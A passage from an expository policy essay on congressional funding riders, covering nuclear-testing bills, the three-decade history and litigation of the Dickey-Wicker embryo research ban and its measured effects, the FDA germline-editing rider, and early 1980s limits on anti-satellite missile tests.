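Within a day of Trump's post, Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts introduced the *No Nuclear Testing Act of 2025*, a funding ban in the usual "None of the funds" form. It had eight cosponsors, none of them Republican, according to the American Institute of Physics bill tracker *No Nuclear Testing Act of 2025* (2025). Representative Dina Titus of Nevada introduced the *RESTRAIN Act* (2025) on 31 October. According to a summary by the tracking site PolicyRisk, it combines a ban on conducting tests with a permanent ban on funding them, with an exception for subcritical experiments.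 The bill had 26 cosponsors by May 2026 but had not left committee, according to Legisletter's *H.R. 5894* (2026).

Another group of Democrats wants to require congressional approval for any test. Nevada's two senators and three colleagues introduced a bill to do this on 5 November 2025 (Office of Senator Catherine Cortez Masto, *Cortez Masto, Rosen, Western Senate Colleagues Introduce Legislation*, 2025). In June 2026 Representative Steven Horsford of Nevada drafted a detailed version to add to the annual defence authorization bill.

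Horsford's text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), would replace the lapsed clause so that only a foreign test after the new law took effect would count as a trigger. Even then, the president would have to give 180 days' notice, with reasons and a cost estimate, and Congress would have to pass a resolution of approval with the votes of two-thirds of all senators. A president could also ask to test for a technical reason, but only if all the officials who assess the arsenal each year agreed that a test was necessary.

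Horsford's proposal would block a test unless Congress acted, whereas section 507, the 1992 provision, would have let a test proceed if Congress did nothing.

Supporters have struggled to get such measures to a vote. In the House Armed Services Committee that same month, Representative Pat Ryan of New York withdrew an amendment on nuclear testing (Salem, 2026, *House NDAA passes nuclear amendments, rejects Garamendi's and others*).

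By autumn 2026 the administration was also trying diplomacy, pressing China to allow reciprocal visits to nuclear sites, according to Atwood and Winkie (2026) in *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits*. On 19 November Trump, Putin and China's president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) calls the promise "woefully insufficient" because the same countries have held formal nuclear talks since 2010 without tangible results. In the 13 months after Trump's order, the United States conducted no explosive nuclear test.

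## How has a one-year ban on embryo research lasted thirty years?

Congress enacted the ban on federal money for embryo research in January 1996 for a single fiscal year and has renewed it ever since. By contrast, Congress meant its 1992 ban on nuclear testing to last indefinitely, but the final phase lapsed after 19 months. The embryo ban stops the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, from paying for work that creates or destroys human embryos. Scientists may still do that work with state or private money.

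Most people call the ban the Dickey-Wicker Amendment, after Representatives Jay Dickey of Arkansas and Roger Wicker of Mississippi. Its wording has barely changed in 30 years, but since 1999 government lawyers have read it to permit research on stem cells from embryos, as long as federal money does not pay for removing the cells.

### The halt that no one enacted

Federal money for embryo research had already stopped once, without a vote in Congress. In the 1970s, in vitro fertilization (IVF), in which doctors fertilize an egg in a laboratory, was still experimental. The health department's rules barred it from funding IVF research until an Ethics Advisory Board had reviewed the proposal. The department created the board in 1978, and that May the board agreed to review a proposal that had already passed scientific review. After the birth of the first IVF baby, Louise Brown, in England that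 July aroused great public interest, the department asked the board to consider the ethics of IVF research in general.

The board reported in May 1979 that the research was ethically acceptable and that federal money could support it. The health secretary never acted on the report, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Stem Cell Research* (2013). The department dissolved the board in 1980 and did not appoint another, but kept the rule requiring a board's review. No proposal could satisfy the rule, so NIH funded no IVF research.

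In 1993 a House committee called the halt a "de facto moratorium" and complained that it had left the field to private money, "without regulation or clear ethical or medical guidelines". Congress ended the halt that June by passing the NIH Revitalization Act, which cancelled the review requirement.

### Clinton's partial refusal

NIH now had to decide which embryo research to fund. In February 1994 it set up the Human Embryo Research Panel, whose members included ethicists, policy analysts and patients' advocates. In September the panel recommended that NIH consider funding research on stem cells and on embryos left over from fertility treatment. More controversially, its recommendations would also have allowed scientists, under limited conditions, to create embryos solely for research.

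An NIH advisory committee accepted the report unanimously on 2 December 1994. The same day, President Clinton told the agency not to put any resources into the "creation of human embryos for research purposes". The panel had received many hostile comments from the public, according to The New Atlantis' *Stem Cell Research Funding*, an appendix to a 2012 report by a bioethics council critical of embryo research.

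Clinton's order did not cover leftover embryos or parthenotes, which are eggs that begin to develop after artificial activation instead of fertilization. NIH therefore continued drafting guidelines for research on leftover embryos.

Republicans had won both chambers of Congress that November. In 1995 the House Appropriations Committee approved Dickey and Wicker's broader ban, which also covered leftover embryos. The full House never voted on the ban separately, as Kearl recounts in *Dickey-Wicker Amendment, 1996*, an entry in Arizona State University's encyclopedia of embryo research.

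The ban reached the president in a bill that few members of Congress wanted to delay. Disputes over spending had shut down much of the government twice that winter, the second time until 6 January 1996. On 25 January the House took up a stopgap spending bill that already contained the ban as section 128. It debated the whole bill for an hour and passed it that evening. The Senate passed it the next day by 82 votes to 8. A veto would have risked a third shutdown, and Clinton signed the bill at once.

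Part of the ban repeated what Clinton had ordered in 1994, but the rest overturned his policy on leftover embryos. NIH stopped work on its guidelines.

### What the rider forbids

The rider bars the use of "funds made available in this Act" to create embryos for research. It also bars their use for research in which embryos are "destroyed, discarded, or knowingly subjected to risk of injury or death" greater than federal rules allow for research on fetuses in the womb.

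The ban defines an embryo broadly, as "any organism", not already protected as a human research subject, that comes from human cells "by fertilization, parthenogenesis, cloning, or any other means". The definition sets no minimum age, so it applies from fertilization. It also covers the parthenotes that Clinton's order had left eligible for funding.

The 1996 version covered only organisms that came from gametes (eggs and sperm). In 1997 Congress added "human diploid cells", cells with two sets of chromosomes, such as skin cells. The New Atlantis presumes that Dolly the sheep prompted the change. Early that year, scientists had announced that they had cloned Dolly by putting the nucleus of a body cell into an egg whose own nucleus they had removed. Without the added words, a lawyer might have argued that a human clone made this way was not an embryo under the rider.

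Congress did not define "organism" or "research", and later disputes were about what those two words meant. The rider applies only to money from the act that funds the labour, health and education departments.

### How Congress renews it

Each year the drafters of the health spending bill copy the rider into its general provisions. The Congressional Research Service lists the law that carried the rider for every fiscal year from 1997 to 2012 and reports no significant change in its wording. Congress passed no regular health spending bill for fiscal 2007 or 2011, but the full-year continuing resolutions that replaced it kept the ban.

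Shorter stopgaps work the same way. The one the House considered in November 2025 (Congressional Record, 2025) continued the previous year's funding "under the authority and conditions" of the earlier acts. That phrase is enough to carry the ban forward without any mention of embryos.

Both Democrats and Republicans have renewed the rider. Democrats controlled both chambers from 2007 to 2010, and Congress renewed it four times in those years. On 9 March 2009 President Barack Obama revoked his predecessor's limits on stem-cell funding. That year's omnibus spending act, which became law two days later, renewed the rider in section 509.

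The rider now in force is section 508 of Division B of the Consolidated Appropriations Act, 2026, which became law on 3 February 2026. NIH's *Notice of Legislative Mandates in Effect for FY 2026* (2026) prints it in full for grant recipients under the heading "Ban on Funding Human Embryo Research". Apart from an updated reference to federal regulations, the text matches the 1997 version.

The House and Senate bills for fiscal 2026 both kept the embryo research ban, according to ERLC's *FY2026 Appropriations Section by Section* (2025). ERLC, the policy arm of the Southern Baptist Convention, supports the ban and lists it with the Hyde Amendment among "key pro-life riders". The Senate Appropriations Committee approved the Senate bill by 26 votes to 3, according to its *Labor, Health and Human Services, Education and Related Agencies Appropriations Act, 2026*.

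The House bill for fiscal 2027, H.R. 9260, repeats the ban's wording, again in section 508. The committee vote on that bill was much closer, at 34 to 28 (House Appropriations Committee, *Committee Approves FY27 Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education Appropriations Act*, 2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its last five bills for the year only on 16 November. A stopgap funds the government through 11 December (The Jerusalem Post, *Donald Trump signs bill to avert government shutdown before midterm elections*). If the stopgap follows the usual formula, it continues the 2026 ban.

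### Are stem cells embryos?

In November 1998 scientists at the University of Wisconsin announced that they had isolated human embryonic stem cells, which can develop into almost any cell in the body. They took the cells from five-day-old IVF embryos, a process that destroys the embryo. The cells can keep dividing in the laboratory for months or years as a "line". The rider did not apply because a private company, Geron, had paid for the work.

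NIH wanted to know whether it could fund other scientists to study such cells. Harriet Rabb, the health department's chief lawyer, advised in January 1999 that it could. She wrote that stem cells "are not a human embryo within the statutory definition", because the definition requires an organism and stem cells cannot develop into one, even in a uterus.

Almost no one would call a dish of stem cells an organism, so that part of Rabb's argument was strong. But the rider also bars money for "research in which" an embryo is destroyed, and someone has to destroy an embryo before anyone can study its cells. Rabb's conclusion held only if taking the cells and studying them counted as separate pieces of research.

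In September 1999, Clinton's own bioethics commission called it a "mistaken notion" that taking stem cells from embryos and studying those cells "can be neatly separated" without harm to science. It recommended that Congress make an exception to the rider so that federal money could also pay for taking cells from leftover embryos. Congress did not do so.

NIH followed Rabb's interpretation. Its guidelines of August 2000 allowed funding for research on stem cell lines from embryos that were left over from fertility treatment and that couples had donated without payment. Clinton left office before the agency made any grants under them.

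### Two presidents, one reading

In early 2001, eighty Nobel laureates urged President George W. Bush to fund stem-cell research, while a Christian group that arranged adoptions of IVF embryos sued to block the Clinton guidelines. Jay Lefkowitz, a White House budget lawyer who reviewed the rider for Bush, later wrote that funding the research "might violate the spirit of the amendment" but not its letter.

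On 9 August 2001 Bush announced that federal money could support research on stem-cell lines that already existed, but not on any created later. Leon Kass, a bioethicist, had told him that funding this research would not make him complicit in the earlier destruction of embryos, as long as he reaffirmed the moral principle and paid for no further destruction. The cut-off date also meant that no one could destroy an embryo in the hope of getting federal funding for research on its cells.

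Bush's lawyers relied on the same separation as Rabb. In January 2002 Alex Azar, then the health department's chief lawyer, concluded that the policy complied with the rider's "plain language" because others had decided to destroy the embryos before Bush announced the policy. Azar also cited an October 2001 report in which the House committee that wrote the spending bill said the rider should not limit stem-cell research that followed the president's policy. The report was not binding, but it was evidence that the committee read the rider as he did.

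Bush had set the cut-off date himself, so a later president could remove it without Congress. Obama removed it in March 2009 and authorized NIH to fund stem-cell research "to the extent permitted by law". NIH's guidelines, in effect from July 2009, made new lines eligible if they came from embryos left over from fertility treatment and the donors had given informed consent without payment. Where practical, the fertility doctor and the researcher had to be different people.

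| Policy | Stem-cell lines that NIH could fund research on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Clinton, August 2000 | Lines from donated, leftover IVF embryos | No grants before he left office |
| Bush, August 2001 | Only lines that existed on 9 August 2001 | 21 lines eligible |
| Obama, July 2009 | Old and new lines that met the rules on consent and source | 200 lines eligible by January 2013 |

All three policies kept federal money away from the step in which scientists removed the cells. They differed over how much of the later research the government would support. Each president could decide that under the rider once lawyers accepted that the two steps were separate.

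### *Sherley v. Sebelius*

Opponents of embryo research challenged the separation in court in August 2009. The plaintiffs included a Christian medical association, an adoption agency and two scientists, James Sherley and Theresa Deisher, who worked with stem cells from adults. Judge Royce Lamberth of the federal trial court in Washington dismissed the case that October, ruling that none of them had suffered the kind of harm required to sue. In June 2010 the appeals court revived the case for the two scientists because they would face more competition for NIH grants if more embryonic lines became eligible.

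Lamberth ruled in their favour on 23 August 2010 and ordered the government to stop funding embryonic stem-cell research under the guidelines. The appeals court suspended his order 17 days later, on 9 September. NIH had 293 such projects that year.

Lamberth found the rider "unambiguous". He reasoned that taking stem cells from an embryo is an essential step in any research on those cells, so the whole sequence counted as research in which an embryo is destroyed, no matter who paid for each step.

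This reading fits the rider's apparent purpose, because government funding for experiments on the cells increases demand for them, which may lead to the destruction of more embryos. The separation also lets a university pay for the destruction with private money and then use federal money for everything that follows.

Lamberth's reading would also have ruled out Bush's policy, because scientists had destroyed embryos to create the stem cell lines it covered. The plaintiffs had not challenged research on those lines, so Lamberth did not have to rule on it. But his reading implied that NIH had been breaking the law since 2002, even though it had funded the research openly, a House committee had approved, and Congress had renewed the rider for years.

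The government argued that "research" meant the project that NIH was paying for. A scientist who orders cells from an existing line destroys no embryo, and the original embryo may have been destroyed years earlier in someone else's laboratory. The rider is also written in the present tense, so it covers research in which embryos "are destroyed", not research that depends on their earlier destruction.

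Congress could have written a broader rule. It had amended the definition in 1997, when cloning raised a new problem, but it left this phrase alone after Rabb's opinion in 1999. However, no one had isolated human embryonic stem cells when Congress first enacted the rider, so its drafters may not have considered whether taking the cells and using them were separate acts, although the 1994 panel had already discussed funding stem-cell research.

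On 29 April 2011 the appeals court sided with the government by two votes to one. Judge Douglas Ginsburg wrote for the majority that the rider was ambiguous and that NIH "seems reasonably to have concluded" that it could fund projects using the cells. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, accusing the majority of "linguistic jujitsu" for "breaking the simple noun 'research' into temporal bits".

Under the *Chevron* doctrine, named after a 1984 Supreme Court case, judges at the time accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous law that it administered. Once the majority found the rider ambiguous, NIH needed only a reasonable reading to win, even if another reading was better.

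Lamberth had to follow the higher court, and he dismissed the case in July 2011. He complained that his court had become "a grudging partner" in what Henderson had called jujitsu. He also rejected the plaintiffs' argument that federal funding put more embryos at risk by encouraging scientists to create new lines. The appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2012, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 7 January 2013.

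The legal basis of the 2011 ruling has been weaker since June 2024, when the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* and told judges to find the best reading of a law themselves. The Court said earlier decisions based on *Chevron* remain binding, so *Sherley* still protects NIH's policy. But a health department that adopted Lamberth's reading would probably face a new lawsuit, and the judges would have to decide what the ban's words mean.

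### Why Congress left the gap open

Opponents of embryo research could have closed the gap by adding a few words to the rider, such as a ban on research using cells from destroyed embryos. Their best opportunity came in the years after 2001, when Republicans mostly controlled Congress. But President Bush was also a Republican, and his compromise depended on the gap. Closing it would have cancelled his policy, which the House committee endorsed instead. Democrats controlled both chambers from 2007 to 2010. When Republicans regained the House in 2011, they would still have needed a Democratic Senate and President Obama to agree.

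Scientific advances probably reduced the pressure to lift the ban too. In November 2007, teams in Kyoto and Wisconsin announced that they had made ordinary human skin cells behave like embryonic stem cells by adding four genes. The columnist Charles Krauthammer declared the debate over, but many scientists disagreed, because they did not yet know whether the new cells were equivalent to embryonic ones and because the technique used viruses that might cause cancer. Still, opponents of embryo research could now recommend an alternative, and researchers had another source of cells that the rider did not restrict.

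Supporters of the research had majorities of their own but used them for a narrower goal than repealing the ban. In 2005 the House passed a bill to fund research on new stem-cell lines from leftover embryos, and the Senate passed it in July 2006. Bush vetoed it the next day, his first veto as president. Congress passed a similar bill in 2007, and he vetoed that too. Neither bill would have let federal money pay for taking cells from embryos. Later bills to write Obama's policy into law did not pass. The Congressional Research Service notes that even if they had, the rider would still have barred federal money for deriving new lines from embryos.

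The best opportunity to remove the rider was in 2009 and 2010, when Democrats controlled the White House and both chambers of Congress, but they renewed it twice. There is no direct evidence of why, but their incentives seem fairly clear. Obama's order had already given researchers most of what they wanted, and private donors could pay for the rest. Removing the rider would have meant defending federal funding for destroying embryos, and possibly for creating them, which Clinton had refused to support in 1994. It would also have reopened an argument over abortion in a bill that funded hospitals, schools and medical research.

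The two sides therefore settled on an arrangement that neither had proposed. Opponents kept federal money from being used to destroy embryos, and supporters obtained federal money for much of the research that followed. Either side could have lost ground by reopening the text, while drafters could keep it simply by copying the same paragraph into the next bill.

A ban that depends on the president alone is easier to reverse, as the history of fetal tissue research shows. In 1988 the Reagan administration stopped federal funding for research with tissue from induced abortions, and Clinton lifted the halt within days of taking office in 1993. In January 2026 NIH again barred federal money for research with tissue from elective abortions, according to Ropes & Gray's *NIH Prohibits Use of Federal Funds for Research Involving Human Fetal Tissue* (2026). A future administration could drop that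 policy on its own, but it would need Congress to drop the embryo rider.

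## What did the embryo-research ban stop?

The embryo rider kept federal agencies from paying scientists to create or destroy human embryos, but the research continued with money from companies, states and private donors. It is hard to say how much more research there would have been without the rider, because Congress enacted it almost three years before anyone isolated human embryonic stem cells, which leaves no earlier period of stem-cell research for comparison. The most careful studies measure the effect of the limits that President George W. Bush placed on stem-cell funding in August 2001, not the effect of the rider.

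### What moved to other funders

NIH can pay for work on existing stem-cell lines, but not for taking new cells from embryos, creating embryos for research or exposing embryos to more than a small risk. Scientists with other funding can do all of this wherever state law allows it. A few states, including Louisiana and South Dakota, restrict embryo research regardless of who funds it.

Private funders immediately took over paying for the removal of cells from embryos. Geron funded the Wisconsin laboratory that first derived human embryonic stem cells in 1998 and continued to support it afterward, and the university's research foundation patented the discovery. For years much of the field depended on that one laboratory's cells. Of the 132 papers published by the end of 2004 that used human embryonic stem cells, 89 used at least one Wisconsin line and 69 used only Wisconsin lines, according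 to Owen-Smith and McCormick (2006), in *An international gap in human ES cell research*. Bush's policy added to the dependence, because the Wisconsin lines were among the few that qualified for federal money.

Laboratories abroad were also deriving stem cell lines. In April 2000, researchers at Monash University in Melbourne and their colleagues reported two, from embryos that couples in Singapore had donated. BioCentury's *Pluripotent, but not quite global* warned that American universities risked falling behind both private companies and foreign academics. Bush had not yet taken office, so his policy played no part in either development.

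### Measuring the 2001 limits

*Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) estimates what American scientists would have done without Bush's limits by comparing stem-cell research with RNA interference, a method of switching off genes. American scientists made breakthroughs in both fields in 1998, but only stem-cell research faced political restrictions. The economists chose 16 founding papers on human embryonic stem cells and 51 on RNA interference. They counted how often scientists in the United States and elsewhere cited those papers each year through 2007, treating each citation as research that built on the cited paper.

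American stem-cell research fell 35 to 40 percent short of the level the comparison predicted. The gap was widest in 2002 and 2003, at about 59 percent, and averaged 29 percent from 2004 to 2007. By the last year, American output no longer differed measurably from foreign output. The 25 leading American universities recovered almost completely after 2003, but other institutions recovered only partly. Papers that Americans wrote with foreign partners dipped in 2001 and then held up.

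None of this evidence measures the effect of the rider, which was in force both before and after August 2001 and so cannot explain a change between the two periods. Bush's policy was also the first under which NIH made grants for this research, so American output fell behind just as federal money became available. Scientists had expected more generous terms under Clinton's guidelines, and the disputed election of 2000 left them unsure what would follow. Furman and colleagues accept that this uncertainty may have discouraged research as much as the policy did.

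Owen-Smith and McCormick had reported a gap between American and foreign publication rates six years earlier, but without a comparison field they could not separate the effect of policy from the ordinary spread of a new science to other countries. Some of their figures suggested that American research remained healthy. American papers appeared in more influential journals on average, and 32 of the 74 institutions that published their first paper on these cells in 2003 or 2004 were American.

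Deriving new stem cell lines is the research closest to what the rider forbids. Moon and Cho (2014), in *Differential Impact of Science Policy on Subfields of Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research*, sorted 993 papers by subject. The American share of papers on derivation, which federal money could not support, fell from 25 percent in 1998–2001 to 13.9 percent in 2002–2005. Over the same period, the American share of papers on turning stem cells into other cell types, which federal money could support, rose from 25 to 31.6 percent.

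One would expect that pattern from the rider, but the evidence is limited. Only 94 of the papers concerned derivation, and the published shares could come from counts as small as 2 in 8 for the first period and 5 in 36 for the second. The rider cannot explain the fall by itself, because it barred federal money for derivation in both periods. Laboratories in China, South Korea and Britain were entering the field at the time. The rider may help explain why American laboratories did not respond by deriving more lines of their own.

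*Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States* (Vakili, McGahan and colleagues, 2015), a later and larger study, found no lasting loss for the United States as a whole. It examined 1,847 papers on human embryonic stem cells published up to 2010 and compared the American share of them with the American share of papers in two unrestricted fields. It also grouped other countries by how strictly their laws and customs limited embryonic stem-cell research.

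| Share of the world's papers, about 1999–2010 | Human embryonic stem cells | Other stem cells | RNA interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 34% | 29% | 34% |
| 34 countries with flexible policies | 54% | 43% | 37% |
| 10 countries with restrictive policies | 11% | 28% | 25% |

The United States did as well in the restricted field as in the other two. Countries with restrictive policies did much worse, and most of those policies made at least some of the research illegal. German law, for example, prohibited scientists from deriving stem cell lines and let them use only foreign lines that existed before 2002 (Russo 2005, *Follow the Money*). Grouping countries by policy required judgement, especially for those that changed their rules, but the difference is large. Banning the research itself seems to have held countries back far more than banning its funding did.

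### The survey that bears on the rider

In August 2010 an order by Judge Royce Lamberth halted federal funding for embryonic stem-cell research for 17 days. That November Aaron Levine, a policy researcher at Georgia Tech, surveyed American stem-cell scientists about the order's effects. His survey is the best evidence on the rider itself, because the scientists' uncertainty about funding came from a dispute over the rider's wording.

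Of the 370 scientists surveyed, 50 said they were delaying plans for embryonic stem-cell research, 34 were shifting away from it and 44 said the uncertainty was hindering their work, according to California Healthline's *Survey*. Scientists were more likely to report a substantial effect from the continuing uncertainty than from the halt, according to Cell Press's *Ongoing policy uncertainty is detrimental for stem cell scientists* (2011). Levine (2013) reported in *Policy Uncertainty, Ethical Controversy and Emerging Technologies* that the harm extended to scientists who worked with uncontroversial cells.

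The survey is limited because the scientists were describing their own plans, and those hurt by the ruling had more reason to reply. It also covered Lamberth's broad reading, which the appeals court rejected, and not the narrower one that has governed NIH in almost every other year. Even so, a threat to federal money can affect more than the laboratories that receive it. Michael Werner, a lawyer who led an industry alliance, told Scientific American, in *A 1996 Federal Budget Amendment Darkens the Future of Embryonic Stem Cell Research*, that investors look to such signs when deciding whether to back a technology.

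### How states and donors filled the gap

California created the largest substitute for federal funding. In November 2004 its voters approved Proposition 71 with 59 percent of the vote, committing the state to borrow $3 billion for stem-cell research over about ten years. NIH spent about $24 million on human embryonic stem-cell research in 2005. Lawsuits delayed the sale of California's bonds, and the state's institute did not award its first grants, worth $12.1 million, until April 2006. Voters approved another $5.5 billion in 2020.

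Other states acted on a smaller scale. New Jersey awarded the first state grants in December 2005, with 17 grants totaling $5 million. *Policy Considerations for States Supporting Stem Cell Research* (Levine, 2006) reports that Connecticut promised $100 million over ten years, and that the governor of Illinois redirected $10 million by executive order after larger proposals had stalled.

Vakili and colleagues cite an estimate that states provided $250 million for embryonic stem-cell research in 2007, compared with the $88 million NIH spent in fiscal 2008. But Furman and colleagues found that only a limited part of the money states had approved had reached researchers by 2007. American output began to recover in 2004, before any state had made a grant, so state money cannot have started the recovery. The leading universities had found donors by then. Harvard's stem-cell institute, set up in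 2004, attracted about $50 million within two years.

State money mattered later. From about 2007, publications rose in the states that had funded the research early and fell in those that never did. California's institutions accounted for 30 percent of American papers. According to SSTI, an organization that follows state science policy, a 2015 study by Levine and four colleagues found that programmes in California and Connecticut helped their scientists outperform the rest of the country, while those in New York and Maryland helped theirs keep pace. Levine found that state laws that permitted or endorsed the research without funding it had no discernible effect.

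The shift in funding also changed where scientists wanted to work. Levine surveyed 365 stem-cell scientists in the autumn of 2005 and about 1,000 biomedical researchers in less contested fields the following January. Among laboratory heads, 34 percent of the stem-cell scientists thought they were likely to leave their institution within three to four years, against 21 percent of the others. Stem-cell scientists in states with restrictive laws were the most inclined to leave. These were intentions, which few scientists could easily carry out. Collaborating with scientists abroad was easier, and almost 30 percent of American papers on human embryonic stem cells up to 2010 had a foreign co-author.

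From 2001 to 2009, universities that used non-federal money to study newer embryonic stem cell lines had to keep that work apart from anything NIH paid for, often in a second laboratory with its own equipment and staff. Fred Gage of the Salk Institute in San Diego said he was limiting his work on human embryonic cells because these arrangements took so much time and money, according to The Scientist's *Bush and Science at Loggerheads*. Obama's 2009 policy removed most of this burden by making newer lines eligible for federal funding. Deriving new lines still requires non-federal money because the rider applies to it.

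### Fertility treatment and oversight

Researchers have studied the rider's effect on fertility medicine less than its effect on stem-cell research. NIH can pay for research that follows the health of patients or of children born after IVF. It cannot readily pay for a trial that compares ways of growing, freezing or testing embryos, because the trial may put some embryos at risk. Clinics and companies have had to develop and test many of these techniques with their own money or their patients'. The loss is hard to estimate because nobody records the trials that scientists never proposed.

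Congress also gave up a means of control. A government that funds research can attach conditions, as NIH does with its consent rules for stem-cell research. NIH makes no grants for embryo experiments, so it cannot set conditions on them this way. Britain, by contrast, requires a licence for embryo research regardless of who funds it.

Federal law does not limit how long a privately funded scientist may grow an embryo. American researchers have relied mainly on the guidelines of the International Society for Stem Cell Research, a professional body. Its 2016 guidelines ruled out experiments on embryos beyond 14 days. The 2021 version dropped the prohibition and proposed no other limit. Johnston, Baylis and Greely (2021) criticized this change in *ISSCR: grave omission of age limit for embryo research*, although they disagree with one another about the ethics of the research.

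Defenders of the rider can answer that publication counts and missing trials do not show whether it worked. Congress limited spending so that taxpayers who regard destroying an embryo as a grave wrong would not have to pay for it. On this view, the survival of private research is not evidence that the rider failed, because stopping that research was not its purpose. In The New Atlantis' *The Stem Cell Debates*, a bioethics council faulted senators for ignoring the moral status of the embryo when they argued for federal funding by describing the suffering of sick relatives.

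Judged by the text of the rider, the ban has worked almost completely. It has done less to fulfill the wider hopes of many supporters, who wanted scientists to leave embryos alone and use other kinds of cells. The rider could not require that of anyone with a private grant.

### A rider that private money cannot avoid

The spending law Congress passed for fiscal 2016 contains a funding ban that does stop privately financed work. The ban covers heritable embryo editing, which changes an embryo's genes in a way that the resulting child could pass on. To try this in patients, a company or clinic needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates trials of new drugs and biological products. The law forbids the FDA to use its money to acknowledge an application for such a trial.

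If the drafters had only barred the FDA from reviewing applications, every trial might have gone ahead, because FDA rules allow a trial to begin 30 days after the agency receives an application unless the agency objects. They prevented this by adding that any such application "shall be deemed to have not been received" and that the permission may not take effect. The 30 days therefore never start, and even a sponsor that has never accepted federal money cannot lawfully begin a trial.

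Congress has kept renewing the rider. A House subcommittee dropped it in 2019, but the full Appropriations Committee restored it within weeks.

The rider's wording also covers mitochondrial replacement, a treatment meant to prevent some inherited diseases. Doctors move the genetic material from a mother's egg into a donor's egg with healthy mitochondria, the structures that supply a cell's energy, so the child inherits a little of the donor's DNA. John Zhang, a New York fertility doctor, helped a couple have a baby this way in 2016 after transferring the embryo in Mexico. The FDA told him the next year that it could not accept an application for a trial in the United States. Britain had legalized the procedure in 2015, and in July 2025 doctors in Newcastle reported the births of eight children.

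Laboratory editing that does not lead to a pregnancy needs no FDA permission, so the FDA rider does not apply to it. The older embryo rider bars federal funding for this work but not private funding. In 2017 scientists at Oregon Health & Science University, working without federal funding, reported correcting a heart-disease mutation in embryos. In 2025 an American start-up, Preventive, raised about $30 million to research embryo editing. Such a company can do this research in the United States, but to start a pregnancy lawfully it would have to go abroad or persuade Congress to drop the FDA rider.

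### When does a model become an embryo?

Scientists can now get stem cells to organize themselves into structures that resemble early embryos, without using an egg or sperm. This creates a problem for the embryo rider that its drafters did not foresee. In 2023 a team at the Weizmann Institute in Israel described models with many features of a human embryo about 14 days after fertilization. Researchers value these models because studying them may reveal why pregnancies fail at a stage that is otherwise very hard to observe.

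In 1997 Congress extended the rider's definition of an embryo to include organisms derived from human diploid cells. Stem cells are diploid, so whether NIH may fund research on an embryo model made from them depends on whether the model is an "organism". Under the test that the health department's lawyer applied to stem cells in 1999, that depends on whether it could grow into a baby.

No one can ethically test whether a human embryo model could develop into a fetus. The International Society for Stem Cell Research's guidelines forbid placing a human model in a uterus, and a 2025 revision also rules out growing one in the laboratory to the point of viability. Animal experiments offer only indirect evidence. In 2023, scientists in China transferred embryo models made from monkey stem cells into female monkeys. Some of the monkeys showed early signs of pregnancy, but no fetus developed.

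For now this supports treating the models as something less than embryos, and NIH has judged proposals case by case. But under this test, the more closely a model resembles an embryo, the more useful it is and the closer it comes to losing federal funding. A laboratory could disable a gene the model needs to develop further, which would strengthen the argument that it is not an organism but might also make it less informative.

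Congress renewed the 1997 definition of an embryo for fiscal 2026 without addressing embryo models made from stem cells, so judges might have to decide what counts as an organism if someone sues over an NIH grant.

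## Did bans on developing particular weapons hold?

Congress has also tried to stop weapons before the armed forces had them. In the 1980s it barred the Pentagon from testing an anti-satellite missile against objects in space, and in 1988 the Pentagon gave up the missile. In 1993 Congress barred research and development that could lead to a new nuclear weapon with a yield below five kilotons. It repealed that ban ten years later, and the Navy eventually deployed a new low-yield warhead. The full ban on anti-satellite tests lasted less than three years, but it did more to stop the missile than the research ban did to stop low-yield weapons.

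### The anti-satellite missile

Armed forces use satellites to find targets, carry messages and watch for missile launches. The Soviet Union began testing a weapon to destroy satellites in 1968, and by the 1980s the US government considered it ready for use. The two countries discussed limits on such weapons in 1978 and 1979 but reached no agreement, according to *ASAT Arms Control* (1985), a history from Congress's Office of Technology Assessment.

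President Ronald Reagan wanted an American anti-satellite weapon. The White House's *The U.S. Anti-Satellite (ASAT) Program* (1987) describes a two-stage rocket, launched from an F-15 fighter, that would release a small homing device to destroy a satellite by crashing into it.

Opponents of the anti-satellite missile in Congress wanted negotiations first. In 1983 the House rejected amendments to deny money for buying the missile and to forbid flight tests without Congress's approval. The Senate unanimously passed a milder amendment by Paul Tsongas of Massachusetts, and Congress enacted a version of it that September. It barred spending on tests of "explosive or inert" warheads against objects in space until the president certified that the United States was trying in good faith to negotiate a verifiable ban with the Soviet Union and that testing was necessary to avert "clear and irrevocable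 harm to the national security". The restriction did not cover laser weapons.

In 1984 the House voted to bar tests until a foreign power conducted one, but the Senate wanted looser terms. The compromise, in the U.S. Congress's *Public Law 98-525* (1984), required the president to certify four things: that he was seeking "the strictest possible limitations" consistent with American security, that testing was necessary, that it would not gravely damage the prospects for talks, and that it complied with the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. He no longer had to seek a ban.

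These conditions left the president to judge his own policy. In March 1984 Reagan had told Congress that he had found no new agreement worth making. On 20 August 1985 he certified that he was negotiating in good faith, in a statement that also called a comprehensive ban unverifiable and against the national interest (Reagan Library, 1985). The law allowed this because it required him to negotiate only for limits that suited American security. On 13 September the Air Force destroyed an ageing research satellite (*Plan to Continue ASAT Testing Reported*, Los Angeles Times).

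### From conditions to a ban

Opponents were already seeking stronger limits. In May 1985 the Senate voted 50 to 35 to reject a moratorium proposed by John Kerry of Massachusetts, according to Voteview's record of congressional votes (*99th Congress > Senate > Vote 95*, 1985). In June the House voted 229 to 193 for an amendment by George Brown of California that barred tests unless the Soviet Union resumed its own (Voteview, *99th Congress > House > Vote 178*, 1985).

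The defence authorization act that November followed the Senate's approach and allowed up to three more tests before October 1986. Six weeks later, Congress adopted the House's approach in a spending act, *Public Law 99-190* (1985), which barred the use of money from "this Act or any other Act" for a test against an object in space until the president certified that the Soviet Union had conducted one after 3 October. The authorization act still permitted the tests, but the Air Force had no money for them.

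The notes to the U.S. Code's *Weapons development and procurement schedules* (2010) trace how the terms changed.

| Law passed | What had to happen before a test | Other limit |
|---|---|---|
| September 1983 | Two presidential certifications | None on the number of tests |
| October 1984 | Four presidential certifications | Two successful tests in one law, three tests in another, for fiscal 1985 |
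| November 1985 | The same four certifications | Three tests before October 1986 |
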